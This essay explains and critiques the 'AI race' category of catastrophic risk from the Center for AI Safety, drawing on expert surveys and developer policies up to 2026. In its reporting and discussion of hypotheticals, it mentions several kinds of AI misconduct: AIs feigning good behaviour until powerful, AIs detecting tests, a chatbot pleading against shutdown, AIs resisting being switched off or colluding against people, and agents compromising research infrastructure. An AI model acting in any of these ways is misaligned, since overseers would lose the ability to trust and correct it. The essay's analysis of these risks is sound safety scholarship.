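# The "AI race" in the Center for AI Safety's account of catastrophic AI risk

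## What does the Center for AI Safety mean by an "AI race"?

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, use "AI race" to mean competition that pushes states and companies to use unsafe AI systems, or to hand control to them, although this is in no one's interest. It is one of four sources of catastrophic risk described in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (the Overview). In the Overview, the term refers to the pressure on everyone in the race, including whoever is winning, whereas everyday talk of an AI race is mostly about who is ahead.

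Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside usually write for researchers who run experiments on AI systems. They wrote the Overview for "a wide audience", as they explain in a footnote, so they use pictures, short fictional stories and a simplified style. Existing writing on AI catastrophes was spread across specialist papers, and they wanted one accessible introduction. Following a practice from risk management, they ask what could go wrong before anything has. The Overview therefore describes many possible disasters rather than forecasting what will happen. Some are more likely than others, and some could not both happen. A "catastrophe" here is an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. An "existential" catastrophe is one from which humanity could never recover, most obviously extinction.

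### Four sources of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the four sources of risk by cause. Malicious use is intentional, as when terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen. The AI race is an "environmental/structural" cause, which means that the risk comes from the situation the actors face and would probably persist if more scrupulous people ran the same companies. Organizational risks are accidental. A laboratory might let a dangerous model leak, or a programmer might flip a sign in the training code, as once happened at OpenAI, so that the system learns to produce the opposite of what its makers wanted. The last source, rogue AIs, has a cause internal to the AI, because these systems pursue goals nobody meant to give them and people can no longer control them.

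The Overview defines the AI race most briefly as competitive pressure that could drive people to deploy AIs unsafely, "despite this being in no one's best interest". The last clause seems odd at first, because it's unclear why anyone would release an unsafe system if nobody gains from it. A few pages later, Hendrycks and colleagues also write that taking part in a race may well serve each participant's short-term interests.

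Both statements can be true at once, because a race of this sort is a collective action problem, in which choices that are rational for each party leave all of them worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues use greenhouse gas emissions as their example. A factory that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of the cut but barely affects the climate, so each factory has a reason to keep polluting whatever the others do. They all end up in a hotter world that none of them would have chosen. Safety testing can create the same problem for AI developers. A developer that spends six months on tests loses customers, and the world is not much safer if its rivals skip theirs.

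The definition covers two bad outcomes. In one, a developer rushes and releases a system that malfunctions or does harm. In the other, the system works as intended, but people lose control because they have handed it too many decisions. Better testing would address the first outcome but do little about the second.

The Overview divides the category into three parts. In the military race, states adopt autonomous weapons and automated command because they fear their opponents will do so first. In the corporate race, companies release products before making them safe, and replace workers with AI, because rivals that do so would otherwise undercut them. The third part, evolutionary pressures, describes both races as a form of natural selection among AI systems, which may favour systems that spread at people's expense.

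The Center has kept all this in its later textbook, where section 1.3 is titled *AI Race*. The short definition there covers only the second bad outcome, in which militaries and corporations hand "excessive power" to AI systems, and lists large-scale war, mass unemployment and an eventual loss of human control as possible results. The review questions at the end also cover unsafe products and natural selection.

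### Where the category ends

Competition affects nearly everything a company or an army does, so the "AI race" category needs a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues set one by classifying disasters that happened without strong competition as organizational risks. They give two examples from 1986. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January, when the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely died down. Three months later, an ill-prepared night shift at Chernobyl, a state-run nuclear plant, mishandled a safety test and destroyed the reactor. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly conclude that ending the AI race would not end AI accidents.

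The distinction is less clear than these two cases suggest. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, NASA's launch culture in 1986 put keeping up the pace ahead of safety, so there was pressure even without a competitor. A third example is weaker. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Overview treats this as an accident without significant competitive pressure because the state ran the facility. But it was a military facility operating during the Cold War, whose arms race is the Overview's own model of an AI race.

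Poor maintenance contributed to the accident at Sverdlovsk and to the 1984 toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The Overview lists Bhopal under the corporate race because the company had skimped on maintenance to cut costs. The two cases differ in why nobody did the maintenance. A single accident can easily have both explanations, and the Center's own wording doesn't always distinguish them. The Overview's executive summary describes companies that "prioritize profits over safety" under the AI race, while a shorter CAIS summary uses the same phrase under organizational risks.

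### A cause behind the other causes

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, and near the end of the Overview they trace several paths from one source of risk to another. The simplest starts with a corporate race. A company in a hurry spends less on information security, and one of its models leaks, giving someone who wants to do harm the means to do it. The race has then produced an organizational failure, which has made malicious use more likely.

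In another of their scenarios, a hurried research team with a weak safety culture mistakes progress in general capabilities for progress in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The faster pace intensifies the competition, and eventually someone releases a powerful system that escapes control. In their military version, an arms race puts more autonomous weapons into service, which makes a later loss of control deadlier. Together, these paths connect the race to each of the other three sources of risk.

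This raises a doubt about the list. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call all four sources "proximate causes", a term that ordinarily means the causes nearest to the harm. But in the story of the leaked model, the person who uses the model is nearest to the harm and the race is furthest from it. Someone dividing the total probability of an AI catastrophe among the four sources could reasonably count that story under any of three.

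A decent reply is that the list serves another purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the four as risk sources "that warrant intervention", and the list holds up well as a set of places to intervene. Better security at one company may stop one leak, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure that led the company to save on security, and its rivals face the same pressure. The Overview has separate proposals to address that pressure, including safety regulation that binds every developer, agreements between states and, perhaps eventually, public control of general-purpose AI.

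The race could also cause some of the outcomes in the Overview without the other three sources of risk. Companies and governments might hand one task after another to AI systems, each time because the systems do it better and competitors have already switched, until people no longer understand how civilization works and could not run it themselves. This would not require a terrorist, an accident or a rebellious AI, so a list of risks without the race would leave it out.

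So the "AI race" category belongs on a list of things to act on, but it is poorly suited to estimating how likely a catastrophe is. This is a problem for the boldest claim in the chapter.

### The most likely cause?

Hendrycks and colleagues end their discussion of the corporate race by writing that if the competitors cannot agree to end their races, that failure "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". They present this as their view, without giving a probability, citing a survey, or comparing the race with the other three sources of risk there. The claim should carry about as much weight as any considered judgement by three people who know the field.

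It is also hard to see what would count as evidence against this claim. If the race contributes to leaks, accidents and losses of control, then almost any AI catastrophe in a competitive industry will have been preceded by a race, and the race will be counted as the leading cause almost by definition. A more precise claim would say how much the probability of catastrophe would fall if the competition stopped and everything else stayed the same. The Overview gives no estimate of that either.

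The closest thing to a test came three years later, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organizations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths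 or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics". Saeri and colleagues define it as competition in an AI "race", in which AI developers or "state-like actors" rapidly develop and deploy systems for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone ones. This definition covers roughly half of the Center's category, including the companies, the states and the unsafe releases. Saeri and colleagues place the surrender of decisions to AI systems under a separate risk, loss of human agency, and selection pressures under another, which concerns interactions among many AI systems.

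The table gives the results of Saeri and colleagues for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | The same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
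| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Competitive dynamics ties for the highest mean severity. It ranks fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophic harm, at 16.6%, but its 95% interval (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with those of the other four, so the order among them means little. These figures support the view that competition is among the gravest risks from AI, but they don't show that it is the most likely route to disaster.

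These figures also concern a loss of $100 billion, which is much milder than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Only experts in a risk rated its severity, and only 68 of the 272 respondents claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

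When Saeri and colleagues let the whole panel choose up to three top concerns, competitive dynamics were not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. The wording of the question may explain this. Panelists were asked which risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years, and a person who fears an arms race may well answer by naming the weapons. The specialists may instead exaggerate the risk they study, but the experts' written comments fit the first explanation. They mention race pressures and first-mover advantages as factors that enable the most severe risks, which is the overlap described in the Overview.

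With pragmatic mitigations, shown in the last column of the table, the figure for competitive dynamics falls by about ten points, one of the largest drops in the study, and ends up below those for weapons, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. This could mean that the race is one of the easier problems to fix. One panellist thought that "very easy things" would ease the race, such as an insurance company that developers jointly own and use to police one another, but was less sure about rivalry between states. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, likewise counts competitive dynamics among the risks that cross borders and may need international coordination.

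However, the scenario assumes that organizations and governments make the effort, which is what is in doubt in a collective action problem. Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. The 7% is an estimate of the danger that would remain if the competitors did what was needed. The experts did not have to estimate how likely the competitors are to do it.

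## How could military and corporate competition end in catastrophe?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two chains of events, one starting with weapons and the other with products. Each step seems sensible to the people taking it, but they end up with too little time or understanding to correct a mistake.

### From autonomous weapons to a "flash war"

The military path to catastrophe starts with lethal autonomous weapons, which find, target and kill people without an officer's order. These already existed in some form when the Overview came out. In 2020 an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights, and in March of that year a drone in Libya probably hunted retreating soldiers with no human oversight. Part of the worry is that voters turn against a war as their own soldiers die, so a government that can attack without risking soldiers has one less reason not to. Remote-controlled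 drones already reduce the risk to soldiers, but they need operators and an enemy can jam them, while autonomous weapons avoid both limits.

But a government considering war must fear retaliation against its cities as well as the deaths of its soldiers, and an opponent with similar weapons could retaliate heavily. The argument works best for a strong state attacking a weak one, which is probably not the kind of war most likely to end in a global catastrophe.

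Cyberattacks are another danger. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. Few groups outside governments could do this, and a state that does it risks a military response. AI could help attackers hide who they are, which would weaken that deterrent and might lead the victim to strike back at the wrong country.

AI also speeds up combat. AI systems can sort through battlefield data more quickly than any staff officer, and once one side acts on their output immediately, the other side can't safely stop to think. It also hands more decisions to AI, which speeds up the fighting again. In the Overview's fictional account of such a war, commanders on all sides would prefer a world with less automation, but none of them trusts the others to hold back.

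The last step is automatic retaliation. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks that might later have struck back without human involvement. If two states relied on systems that retaliate automatically, a false alarm in one could start a real attack, and the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. The market soon recovered, but the loss of life in a flash war would be irreversible.

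The Overview also draws a parallel with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. The incident is good evidence that warning systems fail and that a person can catch the failure, but weaker evidence that competition removes the person. After decades of arms racing, the Soviet Union still had a human making that decision during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. The Overview's argument therefore depends on AI changing the incentives, either by making human judgement look much worse than the machine's or by leaving no time for it.

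### A 10% chance of extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues also think leaders might take such risks knowingly. They imagine military leaders who estimate a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AIs if they adopt more autonomous weapons, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may rationally accept the 10% risk.

Whether this is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If defeat is a loss of D, extinction is a loss of X, and automating prevents defeat unless it causes extinction, then automating has an expected loss of 0.10X and holding back has an expected loss of 0.99D. Automating has the lower expected loss only if extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

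That is a demanding condition. Suppose a country has 5% of the world's population and defeat would kill all of its citizens. A leader who counted all lives equally should still treat extinction as 20 times as bad, and hold back. The example needs leaders who value their own people far more than everyone else, which is unfortunately plausible of leaders at war.

The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. It falls from 9.9 to 5.4 if automating leaves an even chance of defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a 10% chance of losing control as a 10% chance of extinction, although people might survive a loss of control. If only half of such losses ended in extinction, the threshold would roughly double.

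The example also leaves out what the opponent does. A side with a 99% chance of defeat is presumably facing an opponent that has automated, and the opponent's weapons could escape control too. Suppose each side's automation carries an independent 10% risk of extinction. If humanity survives, each side has a 50% chance of losing when both or neither have automated, and a side that automates alone wins 99% of the time. If defeat counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 4, one side's expected losses are as follows.

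| | Opponent holds back | Opponent automates |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| This side automates | 0.41 | 1.17 |

Each side loses less by automating, whatever its opponent does. Both therefore automate, and each has an expected loss of 1.17, compared with 0.50 if both had held back. The chance of extinction rises from zero to 19%, and neither side is more likely to win. The Overview bases its case for cooperation on this collective action problem.

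It also suggests a second way out. If both sides counted extinction as six times as bad as defeat, holding back would be the better choice in both columns, even without a treaty. Better evidence about the danger could therefore partly replace an agreement, provided that leaders believed it. The evidence from the Cold War is mixed. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", so leaders do run risks of this size, but both sides also backed down.

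### From rushed products to dependence

The corporate path to catastrophe starts with companies trying to be first rather than safest. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said, "A race starts today." Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

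Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the dangers of competition with disasters from older industries. Ford, losing ground to imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing, racing Airbus to offer a more fuel-efficient plane, added a flight-control system to the 737 MAX without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. Their third example is the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands.

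Boeing is the best of the three analogies because it had a direct rival, a deadline and a complex automated system that its users did not fully understand. The case also gives reason to doubt that regulation will solve the problem, since US regulators had certified the aircraft. Bhopal fits less well because the plant was cutting costs as its profits fell, which looks more like a struggling business than a race to market. The Pinto falls between the two because Ford faced clear time pressure, but engineers already knew how to reduce the hazard.

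Hendrycks and colleagues also picked all three cases because something went wrong. Airlines compete fiercely too, yet flying is still one of the safest ways to travel. The analogies show that competition can lead a company to sell something dangerous, but not how often it does. In each case the damage was also limited, so courts, regulators and rivals could learn from it. The Overview's larger claim concerns products whose first serious failure might leave no one alive to learn from it.

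In the next part of the chain, companies replace employees with AI systems that do the job well, are cheaper, work around the clock and can be copied as needed. Companies that refuse are driven out of business by their competitors. People then have less reason to learn the skills that the machines have taken over, and they gradually fall into the dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues call "enfeeblement".

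Automated AI research could speed all of this up. The Overview imagines 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Each copy could do 25 years of thinking in three months. But research also needs experiments, and faster thinking wouldn't by itself provide 100 times as much computing power to run them.

This was speculation in 2023, but by late 2026 developers were measuring it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training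 runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety threshold for the point at which AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company announced that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the announcement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

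These figures support the first half of the Overview's claim, that AI is taking over AI research, but they don't yet show people losing their place in it. In an earlier instalment, from September, OpenAI reported that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. It also expected the new bottlenecks to be the tasks agents do worst and the supply of computing power. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves. Still, a doubling in seven months is fast, and the share of work that needs a person is shrinking.

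### What developers and governments have done

If the Overview is right, even careful companies can be expected to loosen their safeguards, or at least prepare to, when rivals loosen theirs. Developers' written policies fit this prediction well. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective". These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

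Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping its models' risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

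The new policy keeps two commitments to delay a highly capable model until its safeguards are good enough. One applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for its own safety. Neither covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case the Overview is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its earlier commitment in anticipation of a race to the bottom.

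In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about the constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring, because if the old promise would not have survived competition, competition was already setting the limits.

The companies' actual conduct has been more mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved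 much of it to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's total reinforcement learning barely slowed.

The clearest counterexample is Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. No specific incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company could extend the delay in January (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, CyberScoop, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan, 2026).

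In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. In his account, caution helps a company recruit, and when job candidates tell its rivals that they chose it for its safety practices, the rivals start to copy those practices. The mechanism is plausible, and the Overview says little about it. But Amodei is describing the strategy of his own company, which had just raised $81 billion in a record stock market listing and could absorb a six-week delay. A company running out of money might find such a delay much harder.

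A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent evidence on the military side. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A developer that tried to limit the military use of its AI suffered for it, and other suppliers will have noticed. This fits the Overview's description of states that refuse to restrict themselves. However, a government can refuse restrictions without handing any decision to a machine, and we can't tell from this case how close anyone is to automatic retaliation.

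### The six remedies

Hendrycks and colleagues propose six ways to reduce the danger, and governments have gone furthest with the first, safety regulation. A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since rivals must take the same precautions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a trade publication.

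These laws already shape what companies publish. OpenAI has issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice. But the laws mostly require disclosure, whereas the Overview proposed barring companies from selling a system without certain safety measures. The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Amodei's proposed legislation is closer to the Overview's proposal because it would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

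Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to host independent evaluators with employee-like access. An industry-wide accord is the right kind of response to a collective action problem, but this one is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can leave. It also does nothing about competitors in China.

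The second remedy, data documentation, would require companies to report and justify the sources of their training data. This may be a good idea for other reasons, but it has the weakest connection to the race, because a developer could document its data perfectly and still release a dangerous model too early.

The third recommendation, meaningful human oversight, matters most for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, whose countries are the two main rivals in AI, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This is close to what the Overview had recommended a year earlier. But it is only a statement, with no means of checking compliance, and it covers the decision to launch but not the warnings that lead to it. Petrov had control of his decision in 1983, and the danger came from a false warning from the computer. An officer with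 five minutes to act on the advice of an AI system that is nearly always right may have formal control of the decision but little practical ability to question the advice.

The fourth remedy is to use AI for cyberdefence, so that fewer attacks succeed and fewer crises begin. The technology for this already exists. In its first tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, as the Chinese journalist 龙 reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*. An attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws, so much depends on whether defenders repair them before attackers exploit them.

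International coordination, the fifth, has barely begun. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help stop a false alarm from spreading. But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, and limits would be hard to enforce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026 that 龙 excerpts, points out that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while others pause may take the lead. The Overview calls for agreements with robust verification, but nobody has yet shown that such verification can work for AI training.

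The last remedy is public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint international project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Public control would end the commercial race, and a project that included the main rivals could also ease the military one. A national project could make the military race worse by giving the most capable systems to a state that fears its opponents. So far the industry has moved away from public control, and Anthropic now has public shareholders in addition to its private competitors.

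## Would natural selection favour selfish AIs?

The Overview's idea that the AI race works as natural selection comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023; the Natural Selection paper). The argument has two premises: that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise limit it.

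Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. One careful laboratory can't prevent this, because others will build less considerate AIs that outcompete the careful laboratory's. If governments and companies keep handing power to such systems to beat one another, the AIs themselves will win the race, rather than the United States, China or any company.

### Three easy conditions

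Hendrycks relies on three conditions formulated by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Any population that meets them will evolve by natural selection, even if it has no genes. Its members must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness).

AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt models to different tasks and give them different limits, and a careless company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Developers reuse the code, data and designs of earlier models, and rivals imitate whatever sells. Some systems also have greater "fitness", which here means only that people or machines copy them, imitate them or keep them in use more widely. Web browsers evolved in the same way when Internet Explorer fell out of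 use and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

But something can meet the conditions without being dangerous. Hendrycks says that musical genres, car designs and legal systems also evolve, and grants that most such things are harmless. AIs differ because they can act on their own and might eventually manage without people. How dangerous this makes them depends on how strong the selection is and what it favours. Hendrycks expects strong selection if AIs change quickly, there are many kinds of them and their makers compete fiercely.

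### How fast a bad trait could spread

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an agent's level of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and E stands for the average over all agents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, so the first part of the equation measures selection. The rest measures transmission, meaning any change in the trait (Δz) between an agent and its copies.

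Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents cut corners on safety, and companies make 1.2 copies of each corner-cutter for every 1.0 copies of any other agent. Let z be 1 for a corner-cutter and 0 for the rest, so that the mean of z is the share of corner-cutters. The average number of copies is 1.1, and its covariance with z is 0.05. If every copy behaves like its original, the share rises by 0.05/1.1 in one round, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten rounds it reaches about 86%.

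Suppose developers correct some of the copied corner-cutters in each round, which makes the transmission part negative. If they correct one in ten, the share settles at 40%. If they correct more than one in six, the share falls towards zero, because each corner-cutter then leaves fewer than one corner-cutting copy on average.

The equation therefore supports neither side of the debate. If nobody intervenes, a type with a 20% advantage takes over the population within a few dozen rounds, but a modest amount of correction cancels that advantage. Much depends on whether developers can detect what they need to correct. A kind of corner-cutter that always escaped detection would keep its full advantage and eventually take over, however diligently developers corrected the others.

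### What counts as selfish?

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI has any intentions. Lions that kill other males' cubs similarly spread their own genes without knowing about genes. His AI examples include a system that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals, a chatbot that pleads with its user not to turn it off, and an AI that automates a job and leaves the worker unemployed, even if it doesn't know what a human is.

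By that standard, a supermarket's self-checkout machine is selfish. The first premise is then easy to accept, since products that spread in a competitive market often do so at somebody's expense. But Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", and compares them to an invasive species. That is a claim about how AIs would behave when people tried to stop them, and the example of self-checkout machines doesn't support it because they don't resist being unplugged.

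The broad sense of "selfish" can support the argument for one kind of catastrophe, the slow loss of control described in the Overview, because that could happen without any AI having it as a goal.

Hendrycks needs a further argument to show that selection would favour AIs that resist control. He argues that companies will more readily switch off an AI that is easy to switch off, so the ones that survive will tend to be deeply embedded in their owners' operations, or good at persuading people to keep them. This is plausible, since old software such as payroll systems is often hard to replace. But buyers may also insist on a reliable off-switch, and it's unclear from his argument which pressure would be stronger.

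### Why cooperation might not save us

Evolution has also produced kindness. Vampire bats feed their hungry neighbours, and people help strangers. Hendrycks considers several explanations for such kindness and doubts that the mechanisms they describe would protect humans from AIs.

Reciprocity makes it worthwhile to help someone who may return the favour, or whose gratitude improves the helper's reputation. It would give AIs a reason to help people only while people had something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than humans might have as little reason to cooperate with us.

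Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they probably carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as rB > C, where r is the relatedness of the two parties, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks appears to reverse the rule in the Natural Selection paper, where he writes that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion that if AIs are hardly related to us, r is close to zero and kin selection would almost never favour helping us at a cost to themselves. Near-identical copies of an AI would have much more reason to help one another.

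Group selection can favour cooperation when cooperative groups outcompete others. But for it to favour cooperation with humans, groups of AIs and humans would have to do better than groups of AIs alone, which is unlikely once AIs are better than humans at everything. Group selection can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others.

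Finally, more intelligent AIs might also be more moral. Hendrycks points out that this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that digital minds could produce more happiness than humans from the same energy and space. Relying on all three assumptions would be reckless, but that isn't evidence that AIs will be immoral.

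The case against reciprocity is weak for the near future because people still decide which AIs to copy and run, which in evolutionary terms is the greatest benefit an AI could receive. The argument only works once people no longer make those decisions.

### Countermeasures

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable, and recommends combining several imperfect defences. Developers can choose training objectives that reward good behaviour, and have an AI weigh several moral theories instead of following one to extremes. But these objectives reward any behaviour that passes the test. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in tests because their software detected when they were being tested, and an AI might do something similar.

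He therefore also suggests an artificial conscience, a separate module inside the agent that checks each possible action and blocks immoral ones, along with tools for inspecting the agent's internal workings. He further proposes an AI "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, in which many AIs, with human help, jointly restrain any AI that seeks too much power. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people.

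Regulation and international agreements would reduce the competition. Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. He adds that people should not build AIs that can suffer. This seems essential if AIs have no rights, since people might otherwise mistreat them on a huge scale.

### Wolves or dogs?

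The philosophers Boudry and Friederich challenge the whole argument in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AIs evolve in the minimal sense, but think that AI development looks more like domestication than like life in the wild. They compare AIs to dogs, which also meet Lewontin's conditions even though breeders have made many of them meek and obedient.

They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations by how closely they resemble the textbook case of natural selection, on dimensions such as how accurate copying is and how much success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is some way from the textbook case. Developers borrow ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, and they can redesign a system from scratch. Above all, they choose what to build and release with some idea of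 the consequences.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, using the minimal one to show that AIs undergo natural selection and then predicting selfishness from what blind selection does in the wild. When people control breeding, the result depends on what they want. This doesn't guarantee safety, because some breeders want fighting dogs and armies want lethal weapons. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the same idea formally. In its model, human rewards determine which copies of an agent persist, and a line of agents dies out if people reward none of its members.

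Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs could "go feral" if they began copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power and money, and that the result could be very dangerous. Even then, they suspect that intelligent AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

Boudry restated the objection in a May 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He argues that the important questions are which traits selection rewards and who controls reproduction. He was responding to a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

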